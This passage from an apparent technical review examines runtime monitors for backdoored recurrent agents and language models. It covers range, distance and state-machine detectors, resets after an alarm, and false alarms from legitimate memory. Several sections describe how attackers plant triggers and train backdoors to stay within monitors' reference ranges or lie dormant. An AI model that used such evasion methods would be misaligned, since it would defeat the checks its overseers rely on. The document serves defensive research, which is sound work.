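A quantile range leaves out the extremes. Let Qⱼ(p) be the value that sⱼ falls below in a share p of the clean recordings. A 2%/98% rule then treats sⱼ as normal between Qⱼ(0.02) and Qⱼ(0.98). A few freak recordings hardly move these limits. In exchange, each value lies outside its range in about 4% of ordinary steps, so a single value outside is no reason for an alarm. The monitor instead counts them:

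N(t) = the number of values sⱼ(t) below Qⱼ(0.02) or above Qⱼ(0.98)

Raise an alarm if N(t) > k.

Vyas and colleagues used a detector of this kind on their maze agent, in the closest published test of what Yang and colleagues proposed. The trigger was the cross of lava squares. To check whether it left a trace in the 256 neurons of the part of the network that chooses actions, they first compared steps in which the agent could see the trigger with steps in which it could see the real goal. Some neurons responded very differently in the two cases, while others responded almost the same way.

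They then built the detector from the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes. They tried three lower limits (0.5%, 1% and 2%) with three upper limits (98%, 99% and 99.5%), and 80 values of k for each of the nine combinations. If the count exceeded k, the detector classified the whole episode as triggered. The 2%/98% rule worked best, with a 92% detection rate and a 3% false-positive rate per episode.

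The detector learned its ranges from clean episodes alone, as a real user's detector would have to. But Vyas and his co-authors needed triggered episodes to tell which of the 720 settings was best. A user who doesn't know the trigger can measure false alarms but not detections, and so might choose a worse setting. The 92% is therefore probably optimistic for a monitor in real use, even on the same task.

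The network was also convolutional, a type commonly used for images, rather than recurrent. The detector responded to the trigger's effect on the network while the lava cross was in view, but a monitor for Yang and colleagues' backdoor would have to detect a change that remains after the trigger has gone. Vyas and colleagues left detectors that track activation patterns over time to future work.

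### Why a count can miss a backdoor in a few cells

Counting disturbed neurons works well if a trigger disturbs many of them at once. Yang and colleagues suspected that an LSTM keeps long-term information in very few cells, which would make a count much less useful.

Consider their 96-unit LSTM with its 192 values. Under a 2%/98% rule, each value is outside its range 4% of the time, so in an ordinary step the expected count is

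192 × 0.04 = 7.68

The count also varies from step to step. If the values were independent, its standard deviation would be √(192 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.7, so counts between 5 and 10 would be common in clean runs. LSTM values are not independent, because units respond to the same inputs and to each other, so the count probably varies more.

Now suppose a trigger pushes the cell states of three units far outside their ranges and leaves everything else alone. The expected count becomes

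3 + 189 × 0.04 = 10.56

If the cell states of three units leave their ranges, the expected count of unusual values rises to 10 or 11, about one standard deviation above normal. Many clean steps would have a count at least as high, so a threshold low enough to catch this change would raise frequent false alarms. If the hidden states of the same three units also leave their ranges, the expected count rises to about 13.4, which is easier to notice, but this happens only if the output gates let the change through.

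The three cells are still easy to find if the monitor looks at them one by one. In a clean run, different values go out of range at different times. After the trigger, the same three stay out. This is a step response, and a rule for it needs a separate counter for each value:

rⱼ(t) = rⱼ(t − 1) + 1 if sⱼ(t) is outside its range, and 0 otherwise

Raise an alarm if rⱼ(t) ≥ m for any j.

The user then has to choose m, the number of consecutive steps. An LSTM's forget gates exist to keep values where they are, so a cell that has left its range tends to stay outside. This makes five consecutive steps out of range far more likely than if each step were independent, when the probability for a given value would be 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million. A value that is out of range in 4% of all clean steps might even be out for the whole of one clean run in 25 and inside in all the others. The quantiles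 would be the same whether the steps out of range were independent or grouped in this way.

The user should record how long each cell's value stays outside its range in clean runs, and set m, the duration threshold for that cell, above nearly all of these durations. Cells that often hold unusual values for a long time will need a large m, and some may be useless for monitoring. Other cells rarely leave their range for more than a step or two, so a longer departure in these cells is much stronger evidence of a backdoor.

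A counter that returns to 0 after one normal step may never reach m if the stored value hovers near the edge of the range. The monitor could instead raise an alarm when a value has been outside the range in, say, 16 of the last 20 steps. A plain count also treats a value just past the 98% limit the same as one far beyond it, so the monitor could use wider limits but give more weight to larger departures. No published work has tested either version on a backdoored LSTM.

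### A joint distance

A per-unit rule, like the minimum–maximum rule, misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. The usual remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from the average clean state and takes account of how the values vary together:

D²(t) = (s(t) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s(t) − μ)

Here μ is the average of the clean recordings and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each value varies and how closely each pair of values moves together. The monitor raises an alarm when D² exceeds a threshold.

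Two values in the internal state might each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. If both are at 1.5, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² is about 2.4. If one is at 1.5 and the other at −1.5, D² is 45. Each value is 1.5 standard deviations from its average in both cases, but the second combination is very unlikely in a clean run because the values normally rise and fall together.

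Several recent detectors for language models use this distance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) applies it to a model's activations during use. It also explains that anomaly detection suits a user who doesn't know the trigger, because it doesn't require assumptions about what causes the odd behaviour, whereas backdoor detection usually assumes a rare word or pattern in the input. *DUP* (2025) measures the distance from the average clean input in each of several layers, keeps the layers that separate the cases best, and combines the result with other measures.

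The distance can also miss a backdoor in a few cells. For 192 values, D² averages 192 in clean runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 if the values follow a normal distribution. If three cells each shift by three standard deviations and are unrelated to the other values, they add only 27 to D², which the monitor would have trouble telling from ordinary variation. The shift is easier to detect if the three cells normally move with others that have not changed.

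A single average can also describe normal values poorly. In the corridor task, a cell might hold 1 after one object and −1 after the other. The average is 0, so a value of 0 gets the lowest possible score, although it never occurs once the agent has seen an object. Dividing the recordings into groups helps here too.

Estimating Σ takes a lot of data because it has 18,528 separate entries for 192 values. Consecutive steps of a run are very similar, so 10,000 steps from 100 runs contain much less information than 10,000 unrelated states would. With too few runs, the distance becomes unreliable, especially for combinations of values that rarely vary.

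### A state machine extracted from the network

The references so far treat each state by itself, apart from the rule that counts consecutive steps. A state machine also describes how one state normally follows another. It consists of a limited number of states and the permitted moves, or transitions, between them. Researchers first extracted such machines from recurrent networks to test and explain the networks. *DeepCruiser* (2018), for example, groups nearby internal states into one abstract state and records a transition between two groups whenever the network moves from one to the other. According to *DeepSeer* (2023), a method called DeepStellar has also been used to detect adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to make a network fail.

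Golshanrad and Faghih (2024), in *DeepCover*, built a monitor that predicts a recurrent network's mistakes while it is running. They fed the training data through the network, collected the state at every step, and used the k-means algorithm to sort the states into groups around central points. Each group became one state of a state machine. For the 64-unit LSTMs they studied, 25 groups were enough. If a new internal state lies too far from the centre of a group at the edge, the program adds a new state to the machine.

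The user can then score a run in several ways:

- **New states:** the number of machine states in the run that never occurred in the training data.
- **New transitions:** the number of moves that never occurred in the training data.
- **Trace probability:** the product of P(A → B) over all the moves in the run, where P(A → B) is the share of recorded moves out of state A that went to state B.
- **Mean transition probability:** the average of the same probabilities.

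The trace probability is the product of the probabilities of each move, so it falls as a run gets longer, even if nothing unusual happens. A run of 100 moves, each with a probability of 0.9, scores about 0.00003. A single move that has not been seen before makes the product zero. Averaging the probabilities avoids both problems, but one strange move then lowers the score of a 100-move run by at most 0.01.

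Golshanrad and Faghih combined these scores with two others in a decision tree, which they trained on correct and incorrect answers from the network. They tested it on networks that recognise handwritten digits and spoken commands. The tree's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen mistake as riskier than a randomly chosen correct answer, was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

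These are good results, but they don't carry over directly to backdoors. The mistakes were ordinary ones, and the tree needed labelled examples, which the user of a backdoor monitor doesn't have. The two other scores, which compare the network's final answer with the answers it gave to training inputs that ended in the same group, accounted for 91% of the tree's predictive information. The four scores listed above, which are the ones a backdoor monitor could calculate without labels, accounted for 9%.

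Dividing the states into 25 groups also loses detail. K-means assigns each state to the nearest centre, and a change in three cells out of 96 may be too small to move the state to another group, in which case the state machine doesn't show the change. If the state moves to another group, the monitor may detect one unusual transition when the trigger appears. But if the network also visits that group in clean runs, all the later transitions may look ordinary. The monitor would then have to keep a record of the first transition, because nothing later in the state machine would show that the backdoor is active.

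### Finding trigger words through changes in the state

A monitor can also measure how much the state changes at each step, instead of the state's value. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020) uses these changes to find triggers in LSTMs that classify text. The attacker adds a sentence such as "time flies like an arrow" to a small share of the training texts and gives those texts a false label. The network learns to assign that label to any text containing the sentence.

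Their method gives each word two scores. The first is the largest change that the word causes in any single entry of the hidden state:

f₁(wᵢ) = maxⱼ |hᵢ,ⱼ − hᵢ₋₁,ⱼ|

The second score measures how much the final hidden state changes when the network processes the text without the word. The method adds the two scores and keeps a list of the highest-scoring words in each training text. It then looks for a word that has a high average score and appears often on these lists. The defender deletes every text that has this word on its list and trains a new network on the rest.

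Chen and Dai tested six trigger sentences on each of four collections of texts, which gave 24 backdoored networks. In every case the method removed over 91% of the poisoned texts, and over 90% of the texts it removed were poisoned. The attacks succeeded at least 92.6% of the time before retraining and at most 14.7% of the time after it. When there was no backdoor, the method still removed 0.9% to 6.9% of the clean texts, with little effect on accuracy.

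This is direct evidence that a trigger can leave a recognisable mark in an LSTM's hidden state. But Chen and Dai's defender has the poisoned training data and the ability to retrain the network, and the user of a runtime monitor has neither. The method also depends on repetition. A normal word can score very highly in one text, and the trigger stands out because it scores highly in hundreds, but it may appear only once while a monitor is running.

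A monitor could calculate f₁ at every step, but it could calculate the second score only at the end of the text, which is too late for an agent that acts before then. Because f₁ uses the largest change in any entry, a large jump in one unit counts in full, however many other units there are. However, f₁ would miss a gradual drift and any change in c that a closed output gate keeps out of h. A large jump also shows only that an input had a strong effect, as many harmless inputs do, and not whether the effect lasts. A monitor could respond to a jump by watching the affected units more closely over the following steps.

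### Backdoors that stay inside the reference

A rule based on ranges or distances gives one-sided evidence. Henzinger and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar input can still produce a value inside the box around the recorded values, although any value outside it differs from everything recorded. An internal state within the reference therefore does not prove that the network has seen no trigger.

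An attacker who controls training can exploit this. They can do the same clean runs as the user to estimate the reference in advance, then penalise the network whenever a triggered state leaves it. The backdoor could then use an unusual combination of individually ordinary values, or a state that normally occurs in some other situation. A joint distance or a state machine makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that detectors based on a model's internal representations can fail when an attacker obfuscates the backdoor in this way.

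To change the network's behaviour, a trigger must put the network in a different state from the one it would otherwise have been in at that moment. But the monitor has no untriggered copy of the same run for comparison. It can only compare the state with those from clean runs, and if one of those is similar, a threshold low enough to flag the triggered state will also flag the clean one.

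## What to do after an alarm: report, reset or block

Yang and colleagues proposed that, after an alarm, the monitor could either report the anomaly to the user or reset the internal state automatically. Other options include switching to a second controller, resetting only the flagged units, restoring an earlier state, and blocking the latest input from changing the state.

| Response | New values of c and h | Loss | What the network does next |
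|---|---|---|---|
| Report to a person | No change | None | Keeps acting from the suspect state until someone intervenes |
| Hand over to a fallback | No change | The network's control of the task | Stops acting while another controller takes over |
| Full reset | Starting values, usually zeros, in every unit | All memory of the run so far | Acts as if the run had just begun |
| Partial reset | Normal values in the flagged units only | Whatever those units stored | Continues with the rest of its memory |
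| Restore a saved state | The values from an earlier step | All memory of the steps since then | Acts as if those steps had not happened |
| Refuse the update | The values from the previous step | The latest input | Takes no action, or a default one, and waits for the next input |

Only reporting an alarm suits a monitor that often raises false ones, because it leaves the network's memory intact. But the network keeps acting until someone responds. If it makes ten decisions a second and a person needs five seconds to respond, it makes 50 more decisions from the suspect state. The brief backdoors that Yu and colleagues built would be over by then.

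A fallback is a separate and usually simpler controller, such as a program that stops a vehicle. It should not come from the same supplier as the network, since it could contain the same backdoor. If it needs its own memory, it has to run alongside the network from the start, or it will take over without any history. The user has to reset the network before giving back control, because the trigger may still be stored in its state.

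A full reset has to zero both c and h in every layer. If the monitor clears only c, the old h enters the gates and the candidate at the next step and can write the trigger back into c. If it clears only h, the next h is calculated from the old cell state. When both are zero, the new cell state is iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ, so every entry lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the current input.

A partial reset requires a replacement value for each unit being reset, and zero can be abnormal. If a cell is usually near 20 at this stage of a clean run, 20 is a better replacement, and the monitor should recalculate that unit's h to match. Replacing many units separately can produce a combination that never occurs in practice. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, had a similar difficulty training language models from artificial starting states.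 Values drawn independently, with a realistic mean and variance, helped their smaller models but not the largest. They suspected that the values in a large model's state depend strongly on one another.

*State-Reification Networks* (2019) suggests getting round this by modelling the distribution of normal hidden states and moving unusual states towards it. Combined with adversarial training, this made networks more resistant to small malicious changes in their inputs. The method could in principle also repair a state altered by a backdoor trigger, but the experiments did not involve backdoors.

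Restoring a saved state preserves older memories, but the state is out of date if the agent has moved since the save. The monitor could correct this by keeping the recent observations and running them through the network again, without the suspected trigger, before the agent acts. Training software uses a similar procedure called burn-in, in which a network processes past observations only to build up its state. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) reports that stored states did no better in training than a zero state followed by burn-in.

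This suggests that a full reset and a replay of recent observations might work as well as a saved state. The comparison is loose, however, because a deployed network's weights stay fixed, while states stored during training also become outdated when the weights change, a problem Kapturowski studied in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*.

Blocking the state update keeps the trigger out of the network's state, but only if the monitor detects the trigger on the step when it arrives. A rule that waits for five abnormal steps has already let the trigger in. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) applies blocking to state space models, the modern recurrent designs used in some language models. After an alarm, its monitor emits no output and leaves the state unchanged. A moving agent may be unable to wait for the next input, which is one reason to replace the suspicious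 observation with a predicted clean one, as *Recover Triggered States* (2023) proposes.

The monitor should save a copy of c, h and the recent inputs before it overwrites anything, because a reset otherwise destroys the best evidence of what the trigger was.

### Why a reset could work

The weights enable the network to respond to the trigger, but only the internal state records that the trigger has appeared. After a full reset at step t, the next state is R(xₜ₊₁, h₀), the same state a newly started network would compute from that input, and the two networks stay identical as long as they receive the same inputs. So no trace of the old trigger remains in the recurrent network, however the attacker stored it. Some agents also keep information elsewhere, such as in a map or a list of recent camera frames, and the reset would have to clear that too.

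The starting state is also a reasonable one to reset to, because a backdoored network has to behave well from there to pass the user's tests. A reset would return the agent to normal, like the second trigger that Yang and colleagues imagined, but the user would not need to know the attacker's pattern. *Plan2Cleanse*, by comparison, adjusts a backdoored agent's behaviour during use without retraining it, but only after the defender has found a sequence that activates the backdoor.

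The main doubt is whether the network will still work if its state is set to zero in the middle of a run. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu argue that recurrent models can perform badly in states unlike those reached in training. Their models process text, where a passage from the middle often looks much like a beginning, so a zero state there is not unusual. But the grid-world agent always began in the bottom row, so it may never have had a zero state together with a view from the middle of the grid.

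Training can prepare a network for resets. In a method called State Passing, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu started 90% of training sequences with the final state from a different text and the other 10% with zeros, so that the model would also work without earlier context. The supplier of an agent could similarly reset it at random points during training.

The user cannot retrain the network, but can reset its state at random steps in clean runs and count how often it still succeeds. An attacker who expected resets could train the network to pursue the hidden goal whenever its state is zero in mid-run. Nobody appears to have built such a backdoor, but this test might reveal one that ordinary clean runs would miss.

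No published study appears to have tested a reset as a defence against a backdoor. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who could send a triggered agent back to the user's corner by manually editing selected units. This supports a partial reset more than a full one, and the researchers had first compared triggered and clean runs to find those units. Later work has concentrated on detection. *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025) revisits the maze agent's monitor but lists the lack of robust methods for removing backdoors among its limitations.

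The evidence about leaving a corrupted state alone is indirect. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) made small malicious changes to the camera images of world-model agents, which carry a recurrent state. One agent averaged 0.749 out of 1 when they altered images in the first half of each episode, and 0.808 when they altered the same number in the second half. They think the early errors remained in the state and affected later decisions. A reset might remove such errors, but an early mistake can also leave a simulated robot off balance or on the floor, which a reset can't repair.

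The same agent averaged 0.771 when Zhang and colleagues altered every second image and 0.937 when they altered every fourth. The clean images in between apparently corrected much of the error. It may therefore be best to wait a few steps after a brief disturbance before resetting. Waiting is less likely to help against a backdoor that the attacker has trained to persist.

### Measuring what a full reset removes

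Buitrago Ruiz and Gu provide a measure, Effective Remembrance, that can put a number on the effect of a full reset. It compares a model's prediction from the whole history with its prediction from recent history alone:

EffRem_T(t) = d(q(· | x₀:T), q(· | xₜ:T))

Here q gives the probability of each possible output at step T, x₀:T is the whole history, and xₜ:T is the part that begins at step t. The distance d is usually the total variation:

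TV(q, q′) = ½ Σ |q(a) − q′(a)|

The sum runs over every possible output a. The result is 0 if the two predictions are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. A zero state is the same as having no earlier context, so the second prediction is the one the network would make at step T if the monitor had fully reset it just before step t. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu used the measure for next-word predictions, but it works equally well for an agent's choice of action.

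Consider the corridor task, in which the agent must remember an object from the first room. Suppose the monitor resets the agent halfway down the corridor. At the junction, an agent with its whole history might turn left with probability 0.95, turn right with probability 0.03 and go forward with probability 0.02. After the reset, the probabilities might be 0.48, 0.50 and 0.02. The Effective Remembrance is

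½ (|0.95 − 0.48| + |0.03 − 0.50| + |0.02 − 0.02|) = 0.47

The reset has turned a nearly certain choice into a guess. But one step after the reset, the agent was still in the corridor and would have gone forward with or without its memory, so the measure would have been close to 0. A user who checked only that step would conclude that the reset was harmless. The measure therefore has to cover many later steps, especially those where the agent makes an important choice.

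A high value means the reset changes the output, which may be an improvement. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters on texts four times as long as those in its training. Its predictions depended heavily on the earliest words, which they considered a fault. State Passing reduced this dependence and helped the model handle long texts. In a triggered run, the backdoor causes some of the difference, so the user should measure the harm a reset does on clean runs.

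The success rate after a reset is still a more direct test for an agent than Effective Remembrance, which compares two predictions from the same recorded inputs. Once an agent turns the wrong way, its later inputs will differ from the recorded ones.

The effect of a reset can also fade. In a state space model, the old state contributes a separate term to each later state, and the model multiplies that term by a retention factor at every step. If the factor is always 0.9, only 12% of the old state would remain after 20 steps without a reset, so by then the reset makes little difference. The effect is harder to predict in an LSTM, because the old state also influences later gates.

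### An agent halfway round an obstacle

Suppose the grid-world agent is heading for the user's corner at the top right and walks into a dead end, where holes block the way up and right. To get around them, it has to go six squares left and then up. After three squares, the monitor raises an alarm. The agent's 3×3 view shows holes above it and open floor on either side and below.

If the alarm is false and the monitor does a full reset, the agent forgets the dead end, which is now out of view. A network that normally heads up and right will probably turn back to the right. It walks three squares, finds the dead end again and needs six more moves to get out, so it makes nine moves instead of three. If the monitor raises the same alarm three squares into every retreat, the agent never escapes. A limit on resets would prevent this. After the second alarm, for instance, the monitor could call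 a person or hand control to a fallback.

After the reset, the agent still has its destination, because training fixed the user's corner in its weights. If the user had instead specified the destination at the start of the run, the reset would erase that too.

Suppose the alarm is correct and one cell stores the goal. Its value is near 0 for the user's corner and near 4 for the attacker's. The monitor sets this cell to 0, recalculates its h and leaves the other 95 units unchanged. The agent still remembers the dead end, so it finishes the last three squares of the detour and then heads for the user's corner. A full reset would also remove the trigger, but the agent would probably make the same six extra moves as before.

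The single-cell reset depends on finding the right cell. A long U-turn may also need a step response, so the flagged cell could be the one that stores the detour. Resetting it would send the agent back to the dead end, as a full reset would.

Other units may also hold a copy of the goal and restore it. Suppose they keep the cell's input gate at 0.5 and its candidate near 1 while the forget gate is near 1. The cell then gains about 0.5 per step and returns to 4 after eight steps. The monitor could repeat the reset at every step, but continual interference can reduce accuracy. When Bonetto capped how much of its state a Mamba model could carry forward, accuracy fell from 100% to 2% or less.

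### When a reset fails

A reset achieves little while the trigger is present. If a sticker stays in the camera's view for 20 steps, the network can detect it again immediately after each reset. Each reset also erases the agent's legitimate memory, and the agent may still act on the trigger between resets. Handing control to a fallback is probably safer until the sticker is out of view.

The backdoor may also do its harm before the monitor reacts, as could happen with the victims in *BACKDOORL*, which fail quickly. A smaller mistake can still change the network's later inputs. For example, an agent that has walked most of the way to the attacker's corner has to find its way back, possibly through surroundings it never encountered in a clean run.

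A saved state is useful only if it dates from before the trigger. Suppose the monitor saves the state every ten steps, the trigger appears at step 12, and a cell leaves its normal range at once. If the monitor waits for five abnormal steps, it raises the alarm at step 16, and the latest save, from step 10, is clean. If it waits for ten, it raises the alarm at step 21, and the latest save, from step 20, already contains the trigger's trace. The monitor therefore has to keep several saves and go back to one from before the first abnormal step. Even that save may be too late if the trigger built up gradually or its trace was initially within the normal range.

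A backdoor that stays dormant until a critical decision makes resetting harder. If the stored trace stays within the reference range while the agent waits, the monitor raises no alarm and so does not trigger a reset.

The user could reset the network on a schedule, whether or not there has been an alarm. If the network resets every 50 steps, no trigger can remain in its internal state for longer than that, even if the monitor never detects it. But each reset also erases everything else in that state. Scheduled resets therefore make most sense for tasks with natural breaks, such as a delivery robot that can reset between deliveries.

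Automatic resets might also create a new weakness. Anyone able to cause false alarms could force an agent to reset repeatedly and lose its memory each time, even if the network contained no backdoor. This is an inference, as no study appears to have demonstrated it. Changes in lighting set off Cheng's monitors, so a lamp might be enough to cause false alarms. A limit on resets would stop the repeated memory loss, but the same person could then force the agent into its fallback. For example, they could halt a delivery robot whose fallback is to stop.

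## Why legitimate long runs can look anomalous

Yang and colleagues concluded that a step response is not enough to identify a backdoored agent, because a clean agent might need one to make a long U-turn. As in the dead-end example, the agent has to remember an obstacle it can no longer see. Some units therefore have to hold a different value until the detour is over, which is also how the backdoored agent stores the patch.

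Yang and colleagues' comparison of averages shows lasting responses to the patch, which always appeared at the same step. Any U-turns by the clean agent would begin at different steps and occur about equally often in both sets of runs, so they would mostly cancel out and the comparison could not have revealed them. A monitor could flag every U-turn because it compares a single run with a reference range.

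### Ordinary memories that resemble a stored trigger

Besides the units that track singular and plural, clean LSTMs can contain other cells that hold a value for a long time. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel's source code. One cell switched on inside quotations, and others switched on inside comments or inside the brackets after an "if" in the code. A single character could shift a cell for as long as the passage lasted, much as the patch shifted cells in the grid-world agent. Several cells had forget gates above 0.9 almost all the time, so they stored values almost perfectly.

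In one example, the quotation cell tracked a quotation of about 230 characters, although the training method could not learn directly from dependencies longer than 100. Such long runs can cause false alarms in a monitor that waits for m consecutive abnormal steps. Suppose quotations make up less than 2% of the clean text, so the cell's "on" value lies outside a 2%/98% range, and the longest quotation in that text has 100 characters. The user might set m to 101, and the 230-character quotation would then trigger a false alarm. Setting m to 231 would prevent this, but a backdoor stored in the same cell could then act for 230 steps before the monitor raised an alarm.

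Research on navigation suggests a possible way to tell a detour from a backdoor trigger. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) reports on agents that navigate without sight and reach their goal in new environments 95.1% of the time. The researchers transplanted the memory of an agent that had finished its route into a second agent. The second agent took shortcuts that skipped the first one's detours, apparently because the memory no longer contained them. If other agents also forget detours, the shift in internal state caused by a detour should end soon after the agent gets round the obstacle, while a shift caused by a persistent backdoor would continue. But waiting to see whether the shift ends gives the backdoor more time to act.

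### Cells that count without a limit

Unlike a stored goal or detour, which settles at some value, a count keeps changing. To count, an LSTM holds a cell's forget and input gates near 1 while the candidate adds or subtracts a fixed amount at each step. Weiss and colleagues point out that neither a GRU nor a simple recurrent network can count without limit; the simple network passes its whole state through tanh at every step. In their test on strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, the GRU began to accept one b too many at 39 a's, although it was trained on strings with up to 100 a's.

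Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, proved a general version of this result for idealised networks whose gates are either fully open or fully closed. Each step adds two values that an LSTM cell could take, one at each end of its range. A simple recurrent network or a GRU can reach only a fixed number of states, however long the input is. So no finite set of clean runs can cover everything a counting LSTM may legitimately do later.

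Consider a cell that adds 0.4 at every step. With both gates fully open, its value after t steps is

cₜ = 0.4t

The user calibrates the monitor on 50-step runs and gets a reference range of 0 to 20. The agent then does a 500-step run and counts correctly throughout.

| Step | Cell state c | tanh(c) | Within the range of 0 to 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.9993 | Yes |
| 50 | 20 | 1.0000 | Yes |
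| 51 | 20.4 | 1.0000 | No |
| 500 | 200 | 1.0000 | No |

The cell state c stays out of range for the last 450 steps, so waiting for several abnormal steps in a row does not prevent the false alarm. The hidden state h looks normal. From about step 23, 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(c) to exactly 1, so h depends only on the output gate. A monitor that reads only h would avoid this false alarm, but it could also miss a trigger stored in c.

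Even with a forget gate slightly below 1, the cell can still leave the range that the user learned from the short runs. If the gate stays at 0.99, the cell reaches about 15.8 after 50 steps and 39.7 after 500, though it can never exceed 40.

The figure of 0.4 comes from a small LSTM in *Counting in Language with RNNs* (Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini, 2018), trained on strings of at most ten a's and ten b's. Its cell state fell by about 0.4 for each a, and it still counted correctly with more than 10,000 of each letter. If its steps stayed the same size, its cell state fell below −4,000, compared with about −4 on the longest training strings. The network's gates also read the cell state. Of the 20 networks of this type, 2 counted correctly past 100,000, but the best of the other 18 reached only 433. The best ordinary LSTM of the same size reached 32.

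Clean networks can use much of their state for counting. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) describes an LSTM in which six of eight units acted as separate counters. Some units in these networks counted the length of the input. *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (2018) reports on a 100-unit LSTM that had to recall the middle item of a 300-item sequence. The whole cell state predicted the current step with an R² of 0.998 (1 is perfect), and the best single unit reached 0.919. The normal state of such a network depends heavily on how long the run has lasted.

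*Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) also found that an LSTM's count could collapse when the input switched from opening to closing brackets. The paper argues that easy tests hide this weakness. On one counting task, average accuracy was 99.3% when the incorrect strings were random, but 74.4% when they closely resembled correct ones. A sudden change in a counting cell can therefore be an ordinary fault rather than the effect of a trigger.

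### State growth in Mamba models

Long inputs also push the internal state of modern recurrent models out of its usual range. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured the state of the 130-million-parameter version of Mamba-2, a state space model, and found that the standard deviation of the state's values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192 in a text. Most of the state stayed stable, and the growth came from particular heads, which are parallel parts of each layer's state.

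Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, saw a similar change in a model with 370 million parameters, even when the input consisted only of line breaks. In one head they examined closely, a few outlier channels caused most of the growth, while most others stayed relatively stable. A monitor would detect a few values leaving their range and staying outside it, which is also the pattern expected from a backdoor stored in a few cells.

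Chen and colleagues attribute the growth to a failure to forget. In three of the eight heads they plotted from one layer, more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution remained after 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). As more tokens arrive, their traces interfere with one another. All but the smallest model almost always found a five-digit number in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but they did badly beyond 16,000, even when the number had appeared recently. Making the model forget more, without retraining it, kept its predictions from worsening as much on long texts.

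Buitrago Ruiz and Gu offer a more general explanation, the unexplored states hypothesis, which is that a recurrent model fails on long inputs if its training covered only some of the states it would reach by running indefinitely. The model overfits to the states that arise early in a text and handles later ones poorly. As evidence, they found that models trained on longer texts handled long inputs better, and that one small model failed on long inputs only after a large amount of training. The two explanations are compatible, since training does not push a model to learn to forget if its state never becomes overfull.

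A recurrent model can have a large state and still work well on long texts. This was true of a model retrained with State Passing, a method that starts most training sequences from the final state of another text. Its state was larger than the original model's at almost every position, but also much more stable over time. A monitor whose normal range was set using the original model might therefore raise alarms throughout a run of the retrained model, even though the retrained model is better.

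The growth does not follow a fixed timetable either. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, recorded the largest state norm, a measure of overall size, in any layer of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used two collections of text:

| Length in tokens | Mathematical texts (ProofPile) | Books (PG19) |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 131 | 159 |
| 2K | 175 | 161 |
| 4K | 893 | 166 |
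| 8K | 1,331 | 876 |
| 16K | 1,142 | 1,241 |
| 64K | 1,158 | 1,243 |

At 4,000 tokens, the norm was more than five times as large for the mathematical texts as for the books. By 16,000 tokens, it had levelled off for both. Clean runs of 16,000 tokens would therefore have covered most of the later growth in these tests. This is not true of the counting LSTM, whose cell state never levels off.

It is unclear exactly where the growth begins relative to the training length. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu say the official Mamba-2 models were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, but Chen and colleagues say 8,000. The first figure is probably right, since Gu helped to design Mamba-2 and the figure fits the jump between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens in the mathematical texts.

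### Telling the causes apart

A state can thus leave its reference range because of a backdoor, because of legitimate memory, or because the network is failing on a long input. The response should depend on which it is:

| Cause | When the shift begins | Behaviour during the shift | Likely effect of a full reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | At the trigger, or at inputs that activate it by accident | Often competent, but serves the attacker's goal | Removes the stored trigger |
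| Legitimate memory | At an event that matters to the task, or gradually as a count rises | Competent, and serves the user's goal | Erases information that the network needs |
| Failure on a long input | As the run exceeds the lengths used in training | Gets worse in general | Restores a familiar state, but loses all context |

Measuring a network's general performance helps to identify these failures. A monitor could compare a language model's predictions with the text that follows and check whether they have become worse as the state grew. Agents often have no such measure during a run. The grid-world agent, for instance, received no reward until the end. An alarm caused by ordinary failure is still useful, because the user should not rely on a failing network whether or not it contains a backdoor.

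Competent behaviour does not show whether a backdoor or legitimate memory shifted the agent's state, because an agent heading for the attacker's corner avoids holes as well as one taking a legitimate detour. A better test is to find the input that caused the shift. If the monitor has saved the recent observations, it can replay them with one changed at a time to find which change keeps the state in range. Chen and Dai's search for trigger words uses a similar comparison. In the grid world, the replay might point to a row of holes or to a coloured patch. A person could then judge that the holes justify a change of course but the patch does not. This works less well if the trigger consists of ordinary objects, such as the lava squares in the maze, or if the shift built up over hundreds of steps.

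Yang and colleagues suggested that the distribution of an LSTM's weights might also reveal a backdoor, because their backdoored agents seemed to use more cells to store information than clean agents did. But a user would need a comparable clean network to know how many cells are normal, and a difficult task could also require more cells.

### What the remedies cost in missed backdoors

The simplest remedy is to calibrate on longer clean runs. Suppose the user of the counting cell records runs of 500 steps, so the reference range becomes 0 to 200 and correct counting no longer raises an alarm. If a trigger then adds 4 to the cell, so that it holds 48 instead of 44 at step 110, the monitor raises no alarm either. At that step, any upward shift of up to 156 would go undetected.

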